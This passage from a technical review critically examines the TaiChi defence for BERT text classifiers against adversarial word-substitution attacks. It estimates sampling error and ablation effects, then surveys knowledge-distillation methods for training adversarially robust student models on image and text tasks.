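| | TaiChi | 93.8 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 45.3 | 50.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent. "Best rival" is the highest score in each column among all the other methods, so it can come from a different method each time. Clean accuracy for augmentation and TaiChi is an average over the four attacks.*

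TaiChi's robust accuracy was higher than augmentation's in all twelve comparisons, by 9.5 points on average, and its clean accuracy was higher on all three datasets. Some of that lead may be due to a weak augmentation baseline. On AG News, augmentation with TextBugger's edits left BERT less robust to TextBugger than no defence did (24.1% against 31.5%), which is hard to explain. TaiChi's largest lead over augmentation, 26.6 points, comes from that same comparison, so it deserves little weight.

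Chen and colleagues compare TaiChi's clean accuracy with that of the best rival and find a loss of up to 1.5 points. Compared with plain BERT, the loss was 0.9 points on SST-2, 0.7 on TREC and 0.6 on AG News.

### The claim of at least three points

Chen and colleagues write that TaiChi's robust accuracy is consistently at least 3% above that of the best existing method, but two of their results show a smaller lead: 2.8 points on TREC under TextBugger and 0.5 points on AG News under TextFooler. If "3%" means a relative increase, the TREC result fits the claim, since 2.8 is 3.9% of 72.4, but the AG News increase is only 1.1%.

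TaiChi's 0.5-point lead under TextFooler on AG News may come from a misprint. The closest rival there is PGD, which is listed at 19.6% under PWWS and 44.8% under TextFooler. In the other 26 rows of Chen and colleagues' results, across all datasets and base models, accuracy is higher under PWWS than under TextFooler. If the two PGD figures were swapped by mistake, the best rival under TextFooler would be augmentation, at 35.9%, and TaiChi's lead would be 9.4 points. The claim would then fail only on TREC, by a narrow margin.

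### How much could chance explain?

Chen and colleagues give no error bars and mention no repeated runs, but the size of the test sets allows a rough estimate. If a model labels a share $p$ of $n$ texts correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true value lies within about 1.96 standard errors in 95% of samples. TaiChi's 20.3% on 1,000 attacked sentences therefore has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, and plain BERT's 7.1% has one of 1.6. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the squares of the standard errors add up. The gain of 13.2 points has a margin of 3.0, so chance in the choice of test sentences can't explain it.

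TaiChi's leads over the best rival are less secure.

| Attack | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 7.6 ± 4.0 | 6.4 ± 6.1 | 3.4 ± 4.4 |
| PWWS | 5.9 ± 4.1 | 4.0 ± 5.9 | 7.7 ± 4.2 |
| TextFooler | 3.0 ± 3.4 | 5.4 ± 6.2 | 0.5 ± 4.4 |
| TextBugger | 11.1 ± 4.3 | 2.8 ± 5.4 | 7.5 ± 4.4 |

*TaiChi's lead in points, with a 95% margin.*

Only six of TaiChi's twelve leads exceed their margin of error, though the margins are somewhat too wide for TREC, where every model was tested on the same 500 questions. TaiChi also came first in all twelve columns, which would be very unlikely if it had no real advantage under these test conditions. The evidence that it has some lead is therefore good, but the size of that lead under any one attack is uncertain, most of all under TextFooler.

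These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Fine-tuning also involves chance, because the final layer starts from random weights and the training texts are in random order. A second training run of the same method could score a point higher or lower, and the published results are not enough to estimate how much scores vary between runs.

### Removing one part at a time

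Chen and colleagues removed TaiChi's contrastive loss, KL losses and second model in turn on SST-2 and tested the results under TextFooler.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 92.6% | 7.1% |
| Contrastive loss only | 92.9% | 12.4% |
| KL losses with second model only | 92.4% | 14.6% |
| Contrastive loss and a KL loss, one model | 90.4% | 19.8% |
| Full TaiChi | 91.6% | 20.3% |

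(The full model's clean accuracy is 91.6% here because this is the TextFooler version alone, and 91.7% is the average over four attacks.)

The contrastive loss alone raised robust accuracy by 5.3 points, and the KL losses alone raised it by 7.5. Both gains are well outside sampling error, but the difference between them is not, so these results don't show which helps more. Together the losses added 13.2 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, so each seems to contribute something the other lacks.

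Neither loss measurably changed clean accuracy when used alone. Accuracy rose 0.3 points with the contrastive loss, or about five sentences out of 1,821, and fell 0.2 points with the KL losses, or about four sentences. It dropped clearly only in the one-model version, where a KL loss directly compares the model's predictions for the original and attacked texts.

That version has no adversarial model and no label loss on attacked text, yet its robust accuracy was only 0.5 points below full TaiChi's. That is a difference of five sentences in 1,000, within the 3.5-point margin of error. Chen and colleagues present the comparison as support for using two models, but it suggests that the second model and its labelled attacked texts may add nothing to robustness once the other losses are in place. Training the model to make the same prediction on attacked text as on the original seems to work about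 as well as training it on the labels.

### Does the second model protect clean accuracy?

The second model's remaining benefit is clean accuracy, which it raised from 90.4% to 91.6%. That is 22 fewer mistakes on the full test set of 1,821 sentences.

When two models label the same texts, the texts that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard choice for this case, uses only the others. Let $b$ be the number of sentences that only full TaiChi gets right and $c$ the number that only the one-model version gets right. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

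$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 3.84$$

With $b - c = 22$, this requires $b + c$ to be at most 126, or 6.9% of the test set. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the two versions disagreed. If they disagreed on 4% of sentences, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.3 to 2.1 points. If they disagreed on 8%, it is −0.1 to 2.5 points. The result is borderline because two versions of the same BERT might plausibly disagree at any rate between 4% and 8%.

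Card and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SST-2 in general. They estimate that its test set has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.0 point between models that are around 97% accurate. Less accurate models usually disagree more often, which raises the smallest difference the test set can detect this often. If two models disagreed on 6% of examples, that difference would be about 1.6 points, more than the gain from the second model.

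The gain is even more doubtful because accuracy varies by chance between training runs. On SST-2, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, measured a clean accuracy of 91.5%, while Dang and Ma (2025), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, measured 92.7%, both for BERT-base with no defence. That 1.2-point gap is as large as the one between the two versions of TaiChi. The two papers' training settings probably differed as well, so chance may not explain the whole gap, but a difference of 1.2 points between single runs is still weak evidence of a gain.

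The evidence that the one-model version reduces clean accuracy is stronger. Its clean accuracy was 2.2 points below plain BERT's, or 40 sentences. McNemar's test would find this difference significant even if the two models had no mistakes in common, which would maximize their disagreement. So a KL loss inside a single model probably reduces clean accuracy on SST-2, and a second model may recover about half of the drop. That would fit the image experiments of Waseda and colleagues, where separate networks also improved clean accuracy. But the effect in TaiChi rests on one dataset, one attack and apparently one run of each version. Five runs of each version would probably settle the question, and they would take little compute with 6,900 training sentences.

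### Consistent predictions and robustness

Chen and colleagues also measured how much an attack changes each version's predictions, using the average KL divergence between predictions for the original and attacked sentences. In the order of the ablation table, the averages were 1.37, 0.52, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12, while robust accuracy rose at every step. Across the five versions, the correlation between average divergence and robust accuracy is −0.91.

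Chen and colleagues take this correlation as support for their hypothesis that consistent predictions make a model robust. The correlation is striking but weak evidence of a cause, because it comes from only five versions that share most of their parts. Chen and colleagues also don't say which model TextFooler attacked to produce the altered sentences. If it attacked each version separately, the correlation is almost guaranteed, because the attack succeeds by making the second prediction differ from the first.

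Low divergence does not guarantee robustness. Before fine-tuning, BERT had an average divergence of 0.003, far lower than that of any trained version, but its robust accuracy was 1.0%. It labelled 49.6% of ordinary sentences correctly, which is about chance. Its probabilities were presumably all close to one half, so a tiny change was enough to flip the label.

In a second measurement, related to clean accuracy, Chen and colleagues compared predictions for sentences with opposite labels, where a large divergence is desirable. The average divergence was 4.23 for plain BERT, 4.78 with the contrastive loss only, 4.09 with the KL losses only, 2.11 for the one-model version and 2.37 for full TaiChi. The five versions rank in the same order on clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that TaiChi's clean accuracy falls because its losses do not account for the difference between opposite labels.

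Lower confidence would produce the same numbers without any change of label. If a model gives a favourable review a probability $p$ of being positive and an unfavourable one a probability $1-p$, the divergence between the two predictions is

$$(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This equals 4.23 when $p$ is about 0.987 and 2.37 when $p$ is about 0.938, so a drop in typical confidence from 99% to 94% would explain the whole change. The KL losses should cause such a drop, since they pull a confident model towards a less confident one. The measurement is also narrow, because every positive sentence was paired with the same negative sentence, and every negative sentence with the same positive one.

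### Averaging the weights

A cheaper way to combine a clean and an adversarial model is to average their weights after training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, each weight of the new model is the midpoint of the two old ones. Chen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on SST-2 and found that TaiChi balanced clean accuracy and robust accuracy under TextFooler better than the averaged models did. They attribute this to the interaction between TaiChi's two models during training. They published the results only as a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The test covered one dataset and one attack, and used the simplest kind of averaging, with the same $\lambda$ for every weight.

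### Larger and newer base models

TaiChi also worked on BERT-Large and on DeBERTa. Augmentation was the only rival defence in these tests, all on SST-2.

| Base model | Method | Clean | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Undefended | 93.5 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 36.4 |
| | Augmentation | 90.9 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 11.7 | 43.5 |
| | TaiChi | 92.9 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 15.4 | 53.6 |
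| DeBERTa | Undefended | 93.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 | 8.8 | 40.7 |
| | Augmentation | 92.5 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 49.2 |
| | TaiChi | 92.6 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 19.3 | 52.7 |

TaiChi's clean accuracy was 0.6 points below the undefended model's on BERT-Large and 0.4 points below on DeBERTa. Either difference alone could be sampling error, but TaiChi scored lower in all five settings, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, so it probably reduces clean accuracy slightly.

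A stronger base model didn't make TaiChi more robust to TextFooler. BERT-Large reached 15.4%, compared with 20.3% for BERT-base, and the gap is larger than its margin of 3.4 points. DeBERTa reached 19.3%, about the same as BERT-base. TaiChi still improved on an undefended model with these other base models, but its failure rate remained high.

### Replications and later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of TaiChi, although the code is public. Three later papers tested other defences on BERT-base and SST-2 under TextFooler, but not TaiChi. Their results still help to show whether Chen and colleagues set up the competing methods properly and how 20.3% compares with other methods' results.

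| Robust accuracy (TextFooler) | Plain BERT | FreeLB | Highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7.1% | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Wang and Lin | 6.6% | 8.6% | 43.3% |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | 8.1% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| Dang and Ma | 6.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |

Plain BERT scored between 6% and 8% in all four papers, so the attacks were probably about equally strong. Wang and Lin also trained on 6,920 sentences and attacked the whole test set, and their results for FreeLB and PGD were within two points of Chen and colleagues'. Zhu, Liu and colleagues got a similar figure for FreeLB. Dang and Ma's figure for FreeLB was the exception at 29.4%, which is higher than TaiChi's result. On AG News, their FreeLB result of 33.2% was close to the 35.2% that Chen and colleagues measured, so the two papers disagree only on SST-2. The agreement among three of the four groups suggests that Chen and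 colleagues did not handicap FreeLB, at least at its default settings. Other settings might make it a much stronger baseline.

The last column is less favourable to TaiChi. Wang and Lin got their best results from temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, here about 10, during training. The simple version had a clean accuracy of 91.7% and a robust accuracy of 41.6% under TextFooler and 50.9% under TextBugger. TaiChi had the same clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy under TextBugger, but only half the robust accuracy under TextFooler. Temperature scaling requires no attacked texts and no second model, and training took only about 1.1 times as long in their test with RoBERTa.

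Some of that 41.6% could be illusory. A model trained this way has to produce logits about ten times as large to reach the same training loss. If the division is dropped after training, nearly all the model's probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, leaving little signal for an attack that uses changes in those probabilities to guide its search. Wang and Lin discuss this danger for badly calibrated models in general, but credit temperature scaling with reducing overconfidence.

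Dang and Ma's method works at test time. It learns which sentence vectors are typical of ordinary text and moves an atypical vector back towards the typical region before the final layer classifies it. It reached 52.6% under TextFooler with no loss of clean accuracy.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran the test most similar to TaiChi's. They trained three defences on texts that TextFooler had altered and then tested them with TextFooler. Robust accuracy was 40.2%, 52.5% and 67.9%, with clean accuracy between 92.3% and 94.2%. Even the lowest robust accuracy is about twice TaiChi's 20.3%. They had nearly ten times as many original training sentences as TaiChi, which probably explains part of the gap, and they tested on SST-2's 872 development sentences instead of its test set. A comparison on the same data might narrow the gap, but on these figures TaiChi's robust accuracy is low for a defence that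 trains on the attack it will face.

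## When does distillation from a teacher make a student robust?

Unlike TaiChi, whose two models train together and change each other, distillation trains a teacher first, freezes it, and then trains a student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Developers usually use it for compression, because a small student often becomes more accurate this way than by training on labels alone. Distillation can also make the student robust, but only with a suitable teacher or with attacked inputs. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

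### Temperature and soft labels

A well-trained teacher is often so confident that its probabilities look almost like hard labels. Distillation therefore divides the logits $a_k$ by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a news classifier produces these logits for a story about the takeover of a chip company.

| | Business | Sci/Tech | World | Sports |
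|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at $\tau = 1$ | 86.2% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Probability at $\tau = 4$ | 44.2% | 26.8% | 16.3% | 12.7% |

The hard label is just "business", while the soft label also shows that the story resembles technology news more than sports news. A higher temperature gives the smaller probabilities for those two classes more weight in the loss.

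If $T_\tau$ and $S_\tau$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $\tau$, the usual loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S(x),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,D\big(T_\tau(x)\,\|\,S_\tau(x)\big)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy with the hard label and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for smaller gradients. Dividing the logits by $\tau$ shrinks each gradient by that factor, and it also brings the two sets of probabilities closer together by roughly the same factor. Only the student receives a gradient, so it can't drag the teacher towards its own mistakes, as TaiChi's clean model can do to the adversarial one.

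### A clean teacher

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. They trained a network on labels, then distilled it at a high temperature into a second network of the same architecture. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports that the student resisted one type of attack, which limits how many pixels may change, but only through gradient masking. The harmful changes still existed, but the attack couldn't find them.

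If a student trained at a temperature of 30 gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 98% at that temperature, its raw logits differ by about 117. When the temperature is set back to 1 for use, the wrong class gets a probability of about $10^{-51}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 30 again or by working with the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner soon broke this defence with attacks under three different limits on the size of the change. The temperature scaling that Wang and Lin tested on BERT also needs to be tested with an attack that rescales the logits.

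Goldblum and colleagues confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10 images. Their clean-trained teacher and the two students distilled from it at a temperature of 30 had clean accuracies between 93.5% and 94.9%, but all three had 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD.

On a text classification task, distilled students were even more vulnerable to attack than their teacher. *RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, distilled it with two existing methods and attacked all three models with TextFooler.

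| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Words changed | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 110 million | 92.3% | 12.4% | 19.3% | 169 |
| PKD student | 67 million | 90.7% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 121 |
| AdaBERT student | 6.4 million | 89.0% | 7.1% | 14.0% | 113 |

The attack succeeded more often against the students and needed fewer word changes and queries. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the students' smaller size and the teacher's fragility. They didn't train the same small networks on labels alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, since AdaBERT has about a tenth of PKD's parameters and was no less robust.

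The students also shared many of the teacher's failures. On attacked texts that had fooled BERT, AdaBERT was right 53.7% of the time and PKD 56.4%. An attacker who can't query a distilled classifier could therefore prepare texts that fool its teacher and expect nearly half of them to fool the classifier too.

Guo and colleagues searched over architectures for a more robust student. They distilled each candidate from BERT, attacked it with TextFooler, and favoured candidates that combined high clean and robust accuracy with a small size. The chosen model had 24 million parameters, a robust accuracy of 45.8% and a clean accuracy of 84.1%. Its teacher was an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so most of that robustness must have come from the architecture. The robust accuracy is probably too high, because Guo and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, which suggests that they chose among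 candidates by their scores on the test sentences. The model also lost eight points of clean accuracy, far more than TaiChi did.

### A robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues tested clean and robust teachers with and without attacked inputs. The students were MobileNetV2 networks (about 2.3 million parameters), and the teachers were ResNet-18 networks (about 11 million). The robust teacher was adversarially trained and had 76.5% clean accuracy and 44.5% robust accuracy.

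| | Student sees clean images only | Student sees attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean teacher | 93.5% clean, 0.0% robust | 84.2% clean, 44.6% robust |
| Robust teacher | 76.9% clean, 38.2% robust | 79.5% clean, 50.2% robust |

*Accuracy of the student on CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack.*

A student distilled from a robust teacher gained most of the teacher's robustness, even though it was trained without any attacked images. One likely reason is that the robust teacher's probabilities depend mostly on features that survive an attack. A student that relied on fragile patterns would often fail to reproduce those probabilities, even on ordinary images.

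This transfer is easy to disrupt. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.95, which gave the hard labels a small weight, the student's clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6% and its robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. Training on hard labels reinforces any pattern that predicts the class, including fragile ones. The choice of teacher also mattered. A larger network trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.6%, but its student reached only 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%.

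Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) adds attacked inputs to make the transfer more reliable:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\tau^2\,D\big(T_\tau(x)\,\|\,S_\tau(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_\tau(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $\delta$ is the change PGD finds to raise the current student's cross-entropy loss. The formula puts the teacher first in the divergence, whereas Goldblum and colleagues list the student first without saying which prediction weights the terms of the sum. The student is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities the teacher gives the clean one. Because the teacher never sees attacked images, the developer can compute its outputs once and store them. Using the teacher's prediction on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

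As the right-hand column of the table shows, even a clean teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6% robust accuracy, so most of the robustness came from the attacked inputs. The robust teacher added 5.6 points. Adversarial training of the same small network without a teacher gave 80.5% clean and 46.9% robust accuracy, and ARD with the larger TRADES teacher raised these to 82.6% and 50.4%. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6% with almost no change in clean accuracy.

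The attacked inputs also make ARD slow to train. It took 41 hours, the same as ordinary adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took 5. A faster version, which updates the attack and the weights in the same pass, also took 5 hours and reached 37.1% robust accuracy.

Guo and colleagues tried distilling from a robust text classifier, with little success. They fine-tuned BERT on adversarial texts, which raised its robust accuracy from 12.4% to 21.3% and barely lowered its clean accuracy. AdaBERT students of this teacher reached only 7.3% robust accuracy, or 7.9% when the distillation data included adversarial texts, compared with 7.1% for the student of the clean BERT. Differences that small could be sampling error even on SST-2's full test set.

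This experiment did not test ARD, because its adversarial texts came from the teacher's fine-tuning and so reflected BERT's weaknesses, whereas ARD attacks the student afresh at every step. The student was also 17 times smaller than its teacher. Fine-tuning the distilled student directly on adversarial texts raised its robust accuracy to 22.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.0% to 73.4%. TaiChi's KL losses with a second model doubled robust accuracy while barely lowering clean accuracy, but both of its models were full-sized BERTs.

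### One clean and one robust teacher

A robust teacher usually has mediocre clean accuracy, and its student tends to inherit that too. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, therefore used two frozen teachers for image classifiers. Their method, B-MTARD, trains the student on

$$w_{\text{clean}}\,D\big(T_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + w_{\text{robust}}\,D\big(T_{\text{robust}}(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

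where $x'$ is an image attacked against the current student. The second term closely resembles TaiChi's KL loss on attacked text, except that the robust teacher doesn't change.

B-MTARD adds two balancing rules. One adjusts the teachers' temperatures to make their predictions equally uncertain. Zhao and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for an even spread over ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher's average entropy was 0.05 and the robust teacher's was 0.96. At each training step, the rule raises the temperature of the more confident teacher by 0.001 and lowers the other's, within fixed limits. By the end of training, the entropies were 1.05 and 0.98.

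The other rule adjusts the weights so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar pace. If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the robust loss to 60%, the target weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The actual weights move 2.5% of the way towards their targets at each step.

B-MTARD gave higher clean accuracy but lower robustness than RSLAD, a distillation method with only a robust teacher. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained with B-MTARD had a clean accuracy of 88.2% and a robust accuracy of 47.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.0% and 51.0% for RSLAD. Zhao and colleagues compare methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, and B-MTARD's average was only 0.3 points higher. The case for a second teacher is better on CIFAR-100, where B-MTARD's clean accuracy was 6.8 points higher than RSLAD's and its robust accuracy 2.5 points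 lower.

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a clean teacher to an existing method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD). The information bottleneck is the principle that a model should keep what its input reveals about the label and discard the rest. Because these amounts of information are hard to compute, IBD approximates the principle by training the student on a robust teacher's labels and matching the student's internal vectors to the teacher's. In the new "joint" version, the clean teacher supplies soft labels and internal vectors for clean images, and the robust teacher supplies them for attacked images.

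| Method (CIFAR-10 images) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.6% | 51.8% |
| Joint version, two teachers | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| Joint version with B-MTARD's balancing | 86.8% | 47.1% |
| B-MTARD | 89.5% | 45.1% |

The clean teacher added 0.4 points, or 40 images in a test set of 10,000, and training took about 1.5 times as long. Takahashi and colleagues give one result per method, so a difference this small could come from chance in training. With the largest student they tried (21 million parameters), clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.2. With the smallest (1 million), clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.7. A larger student may have more capacity to learn from both teachers.

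In the third row, adding B-MTARD's balancing rules raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.8. Much of B-MTARD's high clean accuracy therefore seems to come from giving the clean teacher more influence, which a fixed weight could also do.

### A clean model that guides the served robust one

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained a clean model alongside a robust one and served the robust one. If $G$ and $R$ are the logits of the clean guide and the robust model, their loss for an image is

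$$\|R(x') - G(x)\|^2 + L\big(G(x),\,y\big)$$

with the squared distance averaged over the classes. The guide sees only the clean image and learns from its label. The robust model sees only the attacked image $x'$ and has no label loss of its own, so it gets its class boundaries from the guide.

Cui and colleagues argue that training on attacked images can still preserve clean accuracy because the attack looks for the change that most increases the loss. The original image therefore has a lower loss than the attacked one, so training the model to classify the attacked image correctly should also help it classify the original. The clean model that guides the training also supplies sensible similarities between classes. An adversarially trained model may be confident that a dog is a truck, while a clean model that is unsure about a dog is more likely to split its probability between dog and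 cat.

On CIFAR-10, their guided model reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 57.6% under PGD, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for TRADES. The lead in robustness doesn't hold under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. In *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the guided model scored 52.2% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.4%, though the guided model kept a 2.5-point lead in clean accuracy.

The squared-distance term in the loss also updates the guide, which can move the guide's decision boundaries to ones the robust model can match. Liu and colleagues found that a guide trained this way produced a more robust model than a frozen, pre-trained guide with the same architecture. This is some evidence against using a stop-gradient to fully block this term from updating the teacher, at least when the teacher is the clean model.

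D2R keeps this arrangement and adds two terms to the loss:

$$\alpha\,D\big(G(x)\,\|\,R(x')\big) + \beta\,\Big|D\big(R(x)\,\|\,G(x)\big) - D\big(G(x)\,\|\,R(x)\big)\Big|$$

where $G$ and $R$ now stand for probabilities. It also chooses attacked images that increase the divergence between the robust model's prediction and the guide's clean one, so both models shape the attack. D2R reached 85.7% clean accuracy and 54.7% under AutoAttack, which is 2.5 points lower and 2.4 points higher than the method of Cui and colleagues.

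The weight $\alpha$ accounts for nearly all of the lost clean accuracy but less than half of the added robustness. In Liu and colleagues' ablation, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 30 with $\beta$ fixed at 1 lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 85.9% and raised robust accuracy from 52.8% to 53.9%. Using both models to generate the attack added another 0.6 points of robust accuracy. The drop in clean accuracy contradicts their statement that both kinds of accuracy increase with $\alpha$.

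The $\beta$ term is meant to align the two models on clean images, but it is zero whenever the two divergences are equal, even if the models disagree. In a two-class task, if the guide gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the robust model gives it 0.1, both divergences are 1.76 and the term is zero. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 20 improved each accuracy by less than 0.2 points. For adapting D2R to sentiment analysis, an ordinary KL divergence would probably be a better choice than this term.

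TaiChi reverses the direction by serving the model that learns its labels from clean text. That model stays close to plain BERT in clean accuracy but gains only modest robustness. Boundary-guided training starts from adversarial training and recovers part of the lost clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it classified just over half of the images correctly under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was about six points below the 94.6% that Zhao and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-18.

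The methods also differ in where their adversarial examples come from, and this may matter more than which model is served. The image methods attack the current robust model at every training step, whereas TaiChi reuses texts that fooled a model trained only on clean data. Fresh attacks take much more computation for text than for images. The image methods used 10 gradient steps per image, while TextFooler needed an average of 169 queries to attack BERT on an SST-2 sentence in tests by Guo and colleagues.

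### Why stronger robust teachers can produce weaker students

In image experiments, teachers that resist more attacks often produce less robust students, contrary to expectation. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (December 2025) distilled models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, into ResNet-18 students. They examined four teachers in detail, all WideResNets larger than the students.

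| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's late drop, in points | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.44 | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.20 | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.01 | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.15 | 98% |

*CIFAR-10 images. The robust accuracies are under AutoAttack. The late drop is the fall in the student's accuracy under PGD from its best epoch to its last.*

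The strongest teacher produced a worse student than the weakest teacher did. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.5%, which was better than the students of two of the four teachers. The 28-10 network is the smallest of the four teachers and had the worst student, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that a small student can't follow a much larger teacher.

Students of the two harmful teachers showed robust overfitting, meaning that their accuracy on attacked training images kept rising while their accuracy on attacked test images fell. Lee and Chung attribute this to the teachers' overconfidence. The harmful teachers assigned the correct class a probability near 1 even on images attacked to fool the student, so their soft labels were nearly hard labels. To test this explanation, Lee and Chung mixed growing amounts of the true label into the outputs of the helpful 70-16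 teacher. The student's predictions under attack then varied more from one training sample to another, and its overfitting increased. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison between teachers, because the teacher stayed the same.

The last column measures attack transferability. An image counts as transferable if, when it is altered to fool the student, the teacher's prediction is at least as close, by KL divergence, to its prediction on the image altered to fool the teacher as to its prediction on the clean image. Across a wider set of teachers, students were more robust when the share of transferable images was higher. A very robust teacher will naturally have a lower share, but that can't explain the gap between 68% and 15% for two teachers with nearly equal robust accuracy.

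Their remedy, SAAD, weights each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, so images on which the teacher is overconfident get little weight. With the strongest teacher, it raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.3%, from 44.9% for the best earlier distillation method, and left clean accuracy at 84.3%. SAAD did better still with a less robust but more uncertain teacher, reaching 52.7% robust and 85.8% clean accuracy.

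In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (May 2026) looked for the training images responsible. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models, using six training methods with ten random seeds per method, and evaluated each model at its best epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a larger network, the number was 1,559, so the set they call "unlearnable" depends on the model as well as the images.

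A teacher's confidence on these images does harm because the gradient of the distillation loss is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student can find no robust feature in an image and stays at 0.5, a teacher at 0.99 produces a gradient of −0.49 at every step, and the student can reduce the loss only by memorising accidental details of that image. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and training on the image does not change the student.

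Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer student network that cannot represent one of two robust features. If the teacher is confident on images containing only that feature, the student memorises noise, and its robust error on new images is at least about one half. If the teacher is uncertain on those images, the error approaches zero. Both students learn the other feature equally well. Because the theorem assumes that the student cannot represent the feature, experiments are needed to show that real networks behave similarly. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 training images with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher became less robust, while the student of an uncertain teacher stayed about as robust as before.

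Overfitting in the teacher had a similar effect. When a network served as teacher for a new copy of itself, the checkpoint from its best epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the overfitted checkpoint from its last epoch made it worse. The easiest precaution is therefore to stop the teacher's training early.

To choose among finished teachers, Lee and Chung propose measuring each teacher's entropy on the images that a single adversarially trained model gets wrong at its best epoch. This entropy predicted student robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with student robustness. Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher with entropy 0.06 averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and students of a teacher with entropy 1.88 averaged 50.6%. Their clean accuracy differed by less than a point. The choice of teacher mattered more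 than the choice of method, since the five methods differed by at most 5.5 points with the same teacher.

The teachers that helped were uncertain mainly on the images the student could not learn. Raising the temperature of a confident teacher would be a simpler fix, but it makes the soft labels less certain on every image, including those the student can learn.

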